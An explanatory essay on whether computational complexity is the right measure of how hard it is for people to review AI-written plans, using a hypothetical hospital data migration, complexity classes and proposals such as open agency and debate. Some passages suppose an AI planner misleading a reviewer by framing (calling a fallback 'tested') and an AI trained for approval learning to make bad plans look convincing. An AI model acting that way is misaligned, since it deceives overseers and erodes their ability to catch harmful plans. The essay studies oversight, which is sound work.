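# Is computational complexity the right measure of how hard it is for people to review plans?

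## What does a plan reviewer do, and what does complexity theory measure?

A plan reviewer decides whether to approve, change or reject a plan before anyone carries it out. Building inspectors do this, and so do the people who sign off software releases. AI safety researchers study plan review because some proposals for using powerful AI systems have machines write the plans and people decide whether to approve them. Researchers disagree about whether people can do this well, and much of the debate draws on computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that measures how much computation a problem needs. Optimists point out that checking an answer is often far easier than finding one, while pessimists reply that checking a plan can also be very hard. Researchers who argue this way assume that computation is what limits the reviewer. But a reviewer can also fail for more ordinary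 reasons, such as not being told about a machine in the basement that the plan will break.

The question arises most sharply in the "open agency" model of Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for early work on nanotechnology. Drexler contrasts it with a single AI agent that forms plans internally and then acts on them. In an open agency, some models propose many plans and others criticise them, while agents with fixed tasks, budgets and schedules carry out the chosen plan in small steps. The original note allowed very capable models to fill any of these roles, but in later versions, such as *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, humans choose the plans with advice from AI systems. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that trust comes from this structure and doesn't require every component to be reliable. Much of the safety therefore depends on judging plans well. Monitors also watch the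 plan as it runs, and people can revise it, but that helps little once a step is irreversible. Drexler's original note grants that humans may be able to read the plans only "with caveats", which it doesn't specify, and adds that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection.

### The hospital plan

Suppose a hospital wants to move its patient records from an old database to a new system in one weekend. An AI system writes a 40-step plan with a short summary on top, and a manager has 20 minutes to approve it. That is 30 seconds a step, if the manager reads nothing else. The manager is competent and knows the hospital well, but has never run a database. The plan has five flaws, and the manager misses each one for a different reason.

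Step 12 loads the appointments, but it needs a table of patient numbers that step 15 produces. Anyone who compares what each step needs with what the earlier steps have produced will find this error, because the written plan contains all the information needed. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) gives the standard definition of a plan as a sequence of actions in which every action's preconditions (the facts that must hold before anyone can take it) hold when its turn comes. In its example, a person in a locked house gets the keys, unlocks the door and leaves. If the first two actions were swapped, the sequence would no longer be a plan, because the person would not have the keys when trying to unlock the door. Step 12 has the same fault, and a review will catch it only if *the reviewer can compute the answer* from the written material in the time available.

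The pharmacy's label printers read the old database. Nobody wrote this down, so the AI's description of the hospital omits it, and the manager doesn't know about it. On Monday morning the pharmacy will have no working labels. A model here is the written or mental description of the world against which someone checks a plan. The loss of labels is an *unmodelled consequence*, an effect the reviewer could understand but which is in neither the plan's model nor the reviewer's own. The manager would understand the problem at once if a pharmacist mentioned it. Rechecking the 40 steps will not reveal it, because the steps would work in the hospital the model describes, which has no label printers. To catch it, the review needs *the model to contain the consequence*.

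The old system showed who had amended each record, and the new one doesn't. A records specialist would call this an audit trail and would probably ask about it within minutes. The manager has no name for it and has never thought of it as something a system might lack. The plan lists the fields that the new system displays, but the manager can read the whole list without noticing a gap. This is a *missing concept*, an idea the reviewer needs in order to ask the right question about the plan but doesn't have. One sentence from a pharmacist is enough to deal with the printers. But a sentence such as "amendment metadata is not retained" doesn't help the manager until someone explains why a hospital might want to know who changed a dose, so *the reviewer must have the concept*.

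Step 31 deletes the backup of the old database, but staff don't confirm that the new system works until step 38. The manager knows what a backup is and could see the flaw with a few seconds of careful reading and no cleverness, but by minute 16 the manager is skimming and misses it. The review fails because the reviewer doesn't look carefully, which is different from a computational limit even though attention is also limited.

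Finally, the AI's summary says that the fallback, the procedure for returning to the old system if the new one fails, was "tested". The AI did test it, but on an empty copy of the database. The word is defensible, but it leads the manager to believe that the hospital could switch back on Sunday night with its records intact. *Framing* is the planner's choice of what to report, in what order, in what words and against which alternatives, and it can mislead whether or not the planner means it to. The condition at stake is that *the planner's account is accurate*. "Accurate" has to mean that a reader who relies on the account ends up with true beliefs about the plan, not just that each word is defensible.

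These five conditions partly overlap. If the AI had listed the lost amendment history under "risks" and explained it, the manager would have learned the concept while reading it, and a more suspicious manager might have asked what "tested" meant. The flaws also make each other worse. For example, deleting the backup early matters much more when the fallback has never run on real data.

A reviewer can also be right to reject a plan without having found all its flaws. A manager who notices only the problem with step 12 will correctly send the plan back. The AI then swaps the steps and returns the plan, which still has four flaws, but the manager now feels that they have checked it.

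### Decision problems and the four classes

Computer scientists have a mature theory of difficulty for only one of the five conditions, the ability to compute the answer. The theory deals with decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions defined exactly for every possible input. "Is 91 prime?" is a single case of the decision problem "given a whole number, is it prime?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* states that difficulty, in this technical sense, is a property of the problem, which has infinitely many cases. The hospital plan on its own therefore has no complexity, but a general question does, such as "given any list of steps, with what each needs and produces, does every step come after the steps it depends on?"

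Input size is the length of the written input, which can be very different from the size of the thing it describes. A 60-digit binary number fits on one line and can exceed the age of the universe in seconds. Planning problems can also be much larger than their descriptions. In Aiello and Georgievski's example of a haulage firm with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, a description of a few lines yields 45 million ways to load a container onto a truck.

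Theorists then ask how the work grows as the input gets longer. For each length, they normally count the work on the hardest input, a measure called worst-case complexity. A complexity class is a set of decision problems solvable within the same kind of resource limit. Four classes come up often in arguments about plans.

P, for polynomial time, contains the problems that some method always solves in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. One such problem is deciding whether two whole numbers share a factor larger than one. Euclid's method is to divide the larger by the smaller, keep the remainder, and repeat with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is 0. For 35 and 12 the remainders are 11, 1 and 0, and the 1 just before the 0 means that they share no factor larger than one. The number of divisions is never more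 than about five times the number of digits, so the method is fast even for enormous numbers. Checking the order of steps in the hospital plan is also in P, because one can go down the list once, recording what exists so far. Theorists care about the line between powers and exponentials because exponentials grow much faster. For an input of size 40, the square is 1,600, while 2 to the power 40 is about 1.1 trillion.

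NP (nondeterministic polynomial) is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, however hard that evidence may be to find. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, compares it to a jigsaw, which may take days to assemble but only a glance to check. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), asks whether there are 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with each other. If someone provides a list of 300 names, a computer can quickly check all 44,850 pairs. Finding such a list among all the possible groups is much harder. The definition requires easily checked evidence only for "yes" answers, and nobody knows a comparably short proof that no such group exists.

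Thousands of problems in NP are "NP-complete", meaning that every other problem in NP translates into them, so a fast method for one would be a fast method for all. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. Most theorists, including Fortnow, expect the answer to be no. However, "NP-complete" does not mean "takes exponential time". The best-known NP-complete problem, satisfiability, is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes an algorithm, announced by OpenAI in October 2026, that counts all such settings in less than exponential time when the formula's clauses have a fixed width. According to OpenAI, this disproves the exponential time hypothesis, which was proposed in 1999 and widely believed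 in the field. The company released a proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The algorithm still does not bring the problem into P.

A problem is in PP (probabilistic polynomial time) if it amounts to asking whether more than half of the possible outcomes of chance are favourable, where each single outcome is quick to check. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk) gives a small example in which someone on a beach wants to build a sand castle. Digging a moat works half the time. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without one, and a failed attempt destroys the moat half the time. The question is whether a plan will more likely than not produce a castle. The answer is no for "dig, build", which succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8, and yes for "dig,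 build, build", which succeeds with probability 9/16.

Plan evaluation is the formal task of computing whether, or how probably, a fully described plan reaches its goal in a fully described model. Littman and colleagues proved that this task is PP-complete for fixed sequences of steps in compactly described, uncertain worlds. One can add up the probabilities of the possible histories by hand for a plan with three steps, but 40 steps that can each go two ways produce about a trillion histories. Simulation avoids much of this work when the answer is clear-cut. If a plan works 80% of the time, a few thousand simulated runs will show that it succeeds more often than it fails. But when the true probability is extremely close to one half, the number of runs needed to tell which side it falls on can grow exponentially.

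PSPACE limits memory in the same way that P limits time. A machine can reuse memory, so it may stay within the limit and still run for a very long time. An example from planning is deciding whether any plan reaches the goal. Aiello and Georgievski's locked house has three yes-or-no facts (is the person inside, do they have the keys, is the door locked), which make eight possible situations and are easy to search. Forty such facts make about a trillion situations, though writing down any one of them still takes only 40 yeses and noes. Aiello and Georgievski place the problem of deciding whether a plan exists among the hardest in PSPACE.

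Each of these classes contains the one before it, in the order P, NP, PP, PSPACE. A class describes how difficulty grows with the size of the input, not how much work a given case takes, so some care is needed in reading this order as a scale of difficulty for reviewers. The house example has only eight situations, yet it is an instance of a PSPACE-complete problem. A method whose number of operations is the cube of the input size is in P, but for an input of size 40 it takes 64,000 operations, which no manager will perform in 20 minutes.

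Worst cases may also be rare. Mole's example is Tetris, where certain questions about how many lines a player can complete are hard in the worst case, even approximately. The proof translates logic puzzles into specially designed sequences of blocks, so very little follows from it about the random sequences that players actually get. The more useful measure for those is typical-case complexity, which is how hard randomly drawn inputs of a given structure are on average, but theorems about average cases are much harder to prove. Another option is to fix some quantity at a realistic value. Checking whether a set of sentences is consistent may be infeasible in general, but it is easy for any set small enough to fit in a person's working memory. In *Computational foundations of the human world*, Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026) want to study markets and bureaucracies as computations, and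 they also emphasize tools that go beyond worst-case analysis.

### The binding constraint

To judge whether complexity is the right measure of how hard review is, we need to compare it with the other things that go wrong in review. We can borrow an idea from optimisation, where a constraint binds if loosening it would improve the result. In plan review, the binding constraint is the limit that, if loosened, would most increase the share of bad plans caught.

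Suppose a group of hospitals receives 100 bad plans a year and its managers catch 30 of them. Software that checks the order of steps perfectly would raise that to 35, while sending each plan round the department heads for an hour would raise it to 60. Computation isn't the binding constraint here, and the content of the model probably is. At a chip factory with complete documentation and thousands of interlocking steps, the software might well help more than the department heads. The binding constraint depends on the plans, the reviewers and the planner, and it can change once someone loosens it.

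The definition doesn't specify how much to relax each constraint for a fair comparison. An unlimited computer is a larger relaxation than an hour of a pharmacist's time, so comparisons make most sense between relaxations of similar cost. The rate of false alarms also has to stay the same, because a reviewer can catch every bad plan by rejecting everything. The hospital plan was designed with one flaw for each condition, so it can't show which constraint binds in practice, and finding that out would take counts from real reviews.

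## How hard is it to check a plan once everything about it is written down?

Checking a fixed sequence of steps is easy when every action in the model has exactly one outcome, because you only have to go through the list once, starting from the initial facts. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that has to swap a heavy ball and a light ball between two rooms. The robot starts beside the heavy ball with a flat battery, and it needs charge to pick up a ball. Lifting the heavy ball or putting down either ball drains the battery, and driving between rooms recharges it.

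A valid plan has nine steps. The robot drives to the other room, picks up the light ball, drives back and puts it down. It then makes a round trip carrying nothing, picks up the heavy ball, drives across and puts it down. The robot needs the empty round trip because its battery goes flat when it puts the light ball down, and without the trip it can't lift the heavy one. A reviewer might want to cut the trip because it looks like a mistake, but anyone who keeps a list of the current facts will see why it's needed.

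The checker keeps a list of the facts that are currently true. Before each step, it looks up the step's preconditions and rejects the plan if any of them is false. Otherwise it deletes the facts that the step makes false and adds those that it makes true. After the last step, it compares the list with the goal. Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification*, note that this takes polynomial time and that standard tools such as VAL work this way. A 40-step plan whose steps each involve ten facts needs a few hundred look-ups. Forty yes-or-no facts allow about 1.1 trillion states of the world, but the plan passes through at most 41 of them. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) describes a checker written in Lean, with a proof that any plan it accepts solves the planning problem as written.

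Membership in P means that a fast method exists, but a given checker may not use it. Sarrof and colleagues studied whether transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, can learn to check long plans by training on short ones. They proved that a transformer can if every action always changes the facts it lists, because it can then tell whether a fact holds by counting how often the plan has switched it on and off. Counting fails when actions don't always change the facts they list. If a plan adds red balls to a bag twice and then removes all the red balls, the count shows two additions and one removal, but the bag has no red balls. The network has to find the last action that affected the fact, and both the theory and the experiments indicate that training on short plans doesn't reliably teach this.

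### When chance enters

Littman and colleagues define a planning domain as a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, a set of goal states, and a transition function, which gives the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. A trajectory is one possible course the plan can take, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its transitions. The value of the plan is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that end in a goal state. Plan evaluation is the problem of deciding whether this value exceeds a given threshold.

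We return to their sand castle example with the plan "dig, build, build". To get the probabilities in the table, we multiply the ones given earlier for digging and building. A finished castle never falls down in the model, so we can end each history as soon as the castle is built.

| Dig | First build | Second build | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| moat | castle | not needed | 1/2 × 1/2 = 8/32 |
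| moat | fails, moat survives | castle | 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 2/32 |
| moat | fails, moat collapses | castle | 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/32 |
| no moat | castle | not needed | 1/2 × 1/4 = 4/32 |
| no moat | fails | castle | 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/32 |

The total is 18/32, or 9/16. The two histories in which the first attempt works add up to 12/32, or 3/8, the same as "dig, build" alone. Using the third step to dig again before building gives only 7/16.

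A 40-step plan can have far too many histories to list like this. But many of them end in the same state, and a checker can merge them by keeping one running probability per state. The sand castle problem has four states (moat or no moat, castle or no castle), so checking a 40-step plan only requires updating four numbers 40 times. Littman and colleagues show that plan evaluation is in P when the input lists every state explicitly.

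Real models usually describe the world by yes-or-no facts rather than by listing its states. Listing every state for 40 such facts would take a table with 1.1 trillion rows, or nearly nine terabytes at eight bytes a row. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) put the typical limit of exhaustive methods at about 100 million states. Computers have improved since then, but each additional fact doubles the size of the table.

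A cleverer method probably can't avoid the table in general, because evaluation with compact descriptions is PP-complete. To prove this, Littman and colleagues turn any logical formula into a model with a single action, which sets each variable to true or false by a coin flip and then records whether the formula came out true. The plan is to take that action once. It succeeds more than half the time exactly when most settings of the variables make the formula true, and deciding that is a standard PP-complete problem. A fast way to evaluate every plan would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem in PP. The plan in this proof has only one step, so a short plan can be as hard to evaluate as a long one if the facts interact in complicated ways.

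The same paper compares checking a plan with finding one. These are the results for compactly described models:

| Kind of plan | Checking a given plan | Finding a plan of limited size |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence, no chance | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed sequence, with chance | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Branches but no loops, with chance | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Loops, with or without chance | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

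NP^PP contains the problems solvable by guessing an answer and then checking it with a PP computation, and it lies between PP and PSPACE. The results in the last column depend on the size limit. Even without chance, deciding whether a plan of any length exists is PSPACE-complete, as in the locked-house example, but the problem drops to NP when the plan has to be about as short as the model's description.

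When a plan contains loops, checking it is as hard as finding it. For example, 40 switches can represent a binary number. The plan "add one until every switch is on" fits on one line but takes about a trillion rounds if it starts from zero. Anyone can see how this loop ends, but if the repeated step is complicated enough, there is no known general shortcut for telling whether the loop ever reaches its goal. Ordinary plans contain loops too, such as "rerun the import until there are no errors".

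### Estimating instead of calculating

PP-completeness applies to deciding exactly whether a plan's value exceeds a threshold. A reviewer usually needs only an estimate, which takes little computation. A computer can simulate the whole plan without building the table of states, because it can use the model's probabilities to draw each next state at random from the current state and action.

The number of runs required follows from a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959 and that is better known as Hoeffding's. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, give it as

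k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where k is the number of runs, ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of a larger one. For an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so k is 18,445. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, and the same 18,445 runs are enough for four states or a trillion. With 40 steps per run, that makes about 740,000 simulated steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. Budde and colleagues consider this bound reliable but wasteful, and the method they recommend (the Clopper-Pearson interval) would need fewer than 10,000 runs here.

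The guarantee holds only if the reviewer fixes the number of runs in advance. Someone who keeps simulating until the result looks good will eventually get one, even from a bad plan. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) found a version of this mistake in most earlier methods for a related problem, where the software has to learn the probabilities by sampling. Those methods reused the same error allowance for every check of the data, which invalidated their proofs.

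This is consistent with the PP-completeness result, because plans whose value is very close to the threshold are still hard to judge. If a plan's outcome depends on 40 coin flips, its value can differ from one half by as little as one part in a trillion. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of runs, so detecting a difference that small would take about 9 × 10^24 runs. Hardly any reviewer needs to know which side of 50% such a plan falls on.

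Rare disasters are a more serious limit. Suppose a plan has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all the patient records. The 18,445 runs above have less than a 2% chance of showing this. Having a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3 million runs, since 0.999999 multiplied by itself 3 million times is about 0.05. Estimating its probability to within a tenth of its value takes several hundred million runs. At a thousand runs a second, 3 million runs take 50 minutes, but having the same 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion disaster would take more than a month. Importance sampling can help by simulating the dangerous events more often than they would really occur and correcting the estimate to account for this. It works well only if someone has a good idea of which events to make more frequent.

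Sampling also helps a planner much less than it helps a reviewer. A reviewer evaluates one plan, or perhaps compares five, while a planner may have to search through trillions. Littman and colleagues wrote in 1998 that simulation was not known to make it easier, in the worst case, to find even an approximately optimal plan.

### Checking a plan against a procedure

Even when a plan involves no chance, checking it can be hard if its steps must also follow an approved procedure. This happens in hierarchical planning, which describes tasks at several levels of detail. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of going to work, which consists of leaving the house, travelling and setting up at the office. One can leave the house by the stairs or by the lift. A plan is valid only if its actions result from breaking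 down the original task in permitted ways. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* that checking whether a plan meets this condition is NP-complete, even when the given sequence of actions is known to be executable.

Suppose several hospital teams each follow a checklist of only "copy" and "verify" steps. The plan is one long list of these steps that doesn't name the teams. To check it, a reviewer must decide whether every step can be assigned to a team so that each checklist is followed in order. This is easy with three teams, but Brand and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete when the number of teams can grow, even though there are only two kinds of action and neither has preconditions or effects.

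The difficulty comes from information that the planner had but didn't pass on. If the plan records which task each action came from, checking it takes one pass. For this reason, *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019), a proposal for a planning competition, required competing programs to submit their task breakdowns along with their plans. Behnke and colleagues showed that a bare list of the breakdowns used isn't enough, because the checker may still have to work out which of many identically named actions came from which task. Checking is easy again if the procedures put all their steps in a fixed order. It is much harder when procedures are general templates with blanks to fill in. Lauer, Lin and Bercher proved in *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* (2025) that checking a plan against such templates can take exponential time if a task may break down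 into nothing.

### One plan of fixed size

A reviewer's work depends on the size of the particular plan being checked. With 20 yes-or-no facts, the table of states has about a million rows, and a laptop can fill it in. With 40 facts, the task needs a much more powerful computer, and with 100, the table has more than 10^30 rows, too many to fill in. All three plans are instances of the same PP-complete problem, so the complexity class doesn't distinguish between them.

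The difficulty of checking a plan also depends on which part of it grows. Suppose the hospital plan has 40 steps but only five of them can go two ways. Then there are at most 32 histories, and a computer can check them all by going through 32 × 40 = 1,280 steps. Doubling the number of certain steps roughly doubles the work, while doubling the number of uncertain ones, from five to ten, multiplies it by about 32. Researchers in parameterised complexity look for methods whose running time may grow very fast in one chosen quantity, such as the number of uncertain steps, but only polynomially in the size of the input. With such a method, a very long plan can still be easy to check if that quantity stays small.

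Hardness results also concern the worst inputs, and it's unclear how closely hospital plans resemble random logical formulas. Littman and colleagues mention early experiments in which random problems from PP behaved much like random problems from NP, where rules of thumb often work well. They also point out that nobody has proved that P differs from PP or even from PSPACE, so calling these problems hard assumes, as most theorists do, that the classes differ. The theorems concern the number of operations a computer needs, and experiments are needed to find out whether people also do worse on the problems that are hard in this sense.

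### What the checker takes as given

Every result above starts from a complete and correct model. The hospital model leaves out the label printers, so all 18,445 simulated weekends end without a problem in the pharmacy, and running 18 million more would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Sampling the real system instead of the model doesn't fully solve this either. Kueffner and colleagues compare not knowing which outcomes are possible to not knowing how many sides a coin has. Unless every possible outcome has some minimum probability, no finite number of trials can rule out an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

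The results also require a stated goal. In the sand-castle model, the only goal is a castle, so a plan that leaves the beach full of trenches scores the same as one that doesn't.

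## What do optimists and pessimists infer from complexity theory?

In Littman and colleagues' results, checking a given plan looks easier than finding one in every case except plans with loops. Optimists about plan review generalise from this pattern to argue that people can supervise AI systems that plan far better than they do. Pessimists reply that the pattern holds only for certain kinds of question, and that "Is this plan safe?" may not be one of them.

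### The optimistic argument

The argument has four steps:

1. For many problems, checking a proposed answer takes far less work than finding one.
2. A reviewer can therefore recognise a good plan that they could never have written.
3. Developers can reward an AI system for plans that pass review, so that it learns to write good ones.
4. AI assistants can do part of the checking, so people can review plans that they couldn't check alone.

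Optimists support the first two steps with everyday experience as well as complexity theory. Referees review a scientific paper in a fraction of the time it took to write, and auditors often catch a fraud with much less work than the fraudster put in. People who can't program can still tell whether software is useful to them.

The fourth step matters most for plans that are too long or too technical for anyone to review unaided. In 2018 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed "amplification", in which a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to copies of an AI system. That year Jan Leike and colleagues proposed "recursive reward modelling", in which AI assistants help people evaluate the next system's work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) traces both proposals, and the debate method described below, to the idea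 that better AI can extend limited human judgement.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, makes the related claim that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He considers a task verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely reflects how good the solution is, and it can rank solutions instead of just passing or failing them. Sudoku meets most of these easily, but a plan to move a hospital's records to a new system over a weekend does badly on nearly all of them. For example, the pharmacy and the finance office may want different things from the system and so disagree about what a good plan is.

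Wei also gives examples of things that take longer to check than to produce. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it's good for people would take years. A site like Instagram, one of Wei's examples of something easy to check, is only partly easy to check. A layperson can quickly confirm that photos load and messages arrive, but can't see whether the site stores passwords safely.

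Wei's most practical point is that work done in advance can make checking easier. An answer key makes a maths competition quick to mark, and a good set of tests does the same for a programming exercise. The hospital could prepare a full copy of its real data and rehearse every proposed migration on it. Setting this up would take effort, but the hospital could then reuse it for any number of plans.

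### Whether P equals NP matters less than it seems

Optimists often cite the P versus NP question. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, published on 3 December 2026, notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the question as unsolved.

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a close relative of P ≠ NP. The result is about computing polynomials with additions and multiplications. For a two-by-two table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have many more terms, but there is a fast way to compute the determinant at any size. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the number of operations needed for the permanent, according to the new proof, eventually exceeds every fixed power of the table's size. Theorists have regarded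 this result as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). But it doesn't settle whether P ≠ NP because, as Eurasia Review explains, a program looking for one affordable route doesn't need to compute a giant polynomial that encodes all the routes.

A proof of P ≠ NP would confirm that some problems are much harder to solve than to check, at least in their worst cases. It wouldn't show whether hospital plans are among those problems, or whether a manager with 20 minutes would do the check. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher, raised a similar objection in Communications of the ACM when GPT-4 was new. Some researchers had suggested that language models could improve their plans by criticising them, partly because checking is often easier than solving. Kambhampati answered that this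 fact about algorithms isn't relevant to a system that guesses at answers instead of computing them. Language models have improved a lot since then, but the logical point still holds, and it applies equally to people who judge a plan by feel.

### Problems where checking is harder

Critics say the optimistic argument is partly circular. Theorists define NP as the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so it isn't surprising that checking is easier than solving for these problems. Checking can be harder than solving for problems outside NP.

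The standard counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, since a program that just prints "hello" halts. But no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. If someone had such a method, they could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts, running forever if the prediction is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The method would be wrong about that program.

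Defenders of the optimistic argument reply that this compares two different tasks. The writer can choose one convenient program, while the checker must handle every program anyone might submit. If both have to answer the same question about the same input, checking can't be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the proposed evidence and solve the problem.

This reply is correct, but a plan reviewer is often in the unfavourable position, because the reviewer has to check whatever plan the planner chooses. The difficulty of a review therefore depends heavily on what the planner hands over. Anyone with a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes, but someone who receives only the product has no known fast way to confirm that it is a product of exactly two primes. If the sender includes the two primes, the recipient can confirm it in well under a second. The hospital teams' checklists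 were likewise hard to verify only because the planner had left out which team did which step.

### "No hidden harm" is a claim about everything

As far as anyone knows, some claims have no short proof. On 18 March 2003 the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. It is easy to check that the route visits every place and has that length, but much harder to check that no shorter route exists. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, which left a possible saving of 69. On 20 May 2004 they proved that no route was shorter than Helsgaun's, after computations that would have taken a single machine about 85 years. The route itself hadn't changed in those fourteen months, as Eurasia Review points out, and the researchers had only ruled out the alternatives.

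The claim "this plan has no hidden harm" has the same form as "no shorter route exists". A reviewer can refute it by finding one bad outcome, but has to rule out every bad outcome to establish it. Problems of this kind typically belong to co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have evidence that a computer can check quickly. If a plan's outcome depends on 40 things that can each go two ways, a reviewer can confirm a reported disaster by working through one combination. They may have to consider about a trillion combinations to confirm that there are no disasters, unless the plan's structure allows a shortcut.

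Plans are harder still to review when opponents can respond to them. For example, a reviewer might ask whether a sequence of actions is the first half of a strategy for seizing control of an organisation. The answer is yes if the planner has a next move such that, whatever the defenders do, the planner has a further move, and so on until the planner wins. Questions that alternate between "there is a move" and "for every reply" are typical of PSPACE.

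These are worst-case classifications, so they don't show that any particular plan is hard to check for safety. The hospital plan, for example, has five uncertain steps and so only 32 histories to search for harm. But the critics do show that the jigsaw comparison is a poor guide to safety questions. Unlike the fit of the pieces in a finished jigsaw, the ways a finished plan might go wrong aren't all visible to someone looking at it.

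### Sending it back, and pointing at the flaw

Optimists have two answers to this. One is that the reviewer can send back anything unclear, so they don't have to classify every possible plan. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches high. If somebody delivers one that is 6.0000001 inches high, you would need a very precise instrument and a theory of where a pile of sand ends to verify it. But you can ask for a taller pile. In the same way, a reviewer who can't tell whether a program halts can refuse it and ask for one that obviously does. The reviewer then has to judge only whether the planner has shown that the plan is safe, which is much easier than judging whether it is safe. Drexler's suggestion that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection follows the same logic.

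Rejecting unclear plans means rejecting some good plans that are hard to explain. It also catches bad plans only when they look unclear. The hospital manager had no reason to send back the statement that the fallback was "tested". An AI system trained to get its plans approved might learn to make them look obvious whether or not they are, and the remaining bad plans would then be the ones the reviewer finds convincing.

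The other answer covers this case. A security hole in a large program may be very hard to find, but it is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. A defender has to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in a single place, but AI critics can take over the search. The reviewer then has to judge only the flaws that the critics report. For example, the manager missed the early deletion of the hospital's backup, but would need only seconds to agree that it is a flaw if a critic quoted steps 31 and 38 side by side.

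One objection to this is that a critic's silence doesn't prove that the plan is sound, so a reviewer who fixes one reported flaw after another still doesn't know when to stop. Some flaws also can't be fixed one at a time. For example, a medical test can avoid missing any disease by always coming out positive, or avoid false alarms by always coming out negative, but it is much harder to build a test that avoids both errors. A subtler objection is that we would rarely notice flaws that are hard to confirm, so knowing of few such flaws is weak evidence that they are rare.

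The last objection leads to a useful proposal to look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and see how common each kind is. Software is a good place to look because a successful attack proves that a flaw is real. The Underhanded C Contest asks programmers to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Optimists report that, in the entries they have examined, outsiders can recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone explains it. Many plans can't be tested the way software can, because the first real test is carrying them out.

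Optimists and pessimists disagree partly about how much a reviewer needs to catch. Optimists tend to think about training, where developers review thousands of plans and catching half the bad ones may be enough to push the system towards better behaviour. Pessimists tend to think about a single irreversible decision. If a hospital is about to delete its only backup, the reviewer needs to catch the flaw in that particular plan.

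### Undecidability

Some pessimists draw a stronger conclusion from the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a truly general AI system infallibly, completely and within reasonable time. Part of the argument uses Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as never producing a dangerous output. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

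One response is that real computers are finite. Gumbau Mezquita attributes to Melo and colleagues (2025) the view that developers could restrict AI systems to finite designs that are guaranteed to halt, and then check them exhaustively. Gumbau Mezquita replies with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no program can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. Developers can check a given finite system, though this may take an infeasible amount of work. However, no algorithm can guarantee safety across all the finite systems that a self-modifying AI might become. Gumbau Mezquita adds that having a second AI supervise the first doesn't solve the problem, because the supervisor would need to be just as general and would be just as hard to verify.

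Little of this carries over to plan review. The theorems rule out a method that gives the right answer for every possible system, whereas a reviewer handles one plan at a time and can refuse to answer. A fixed list of 40 steps in a model with 40 yes-or-no facts always ends, and exhaustive checking could in principle answer any question about it. The argument is stronger when a plan includes a step like "then install an improved version of the planner". The reviewer would then have to either judge the behaviour of a program that doesn't exist yet or reject the step.

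### How debate works

The most developed optimistic proposal is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides which is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a large software change. One AI writes the code, and a second claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI explains the function line by line, and the second disputes only one line, which calls an outside library. The first quotes the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version is installed, without having read most of the code.

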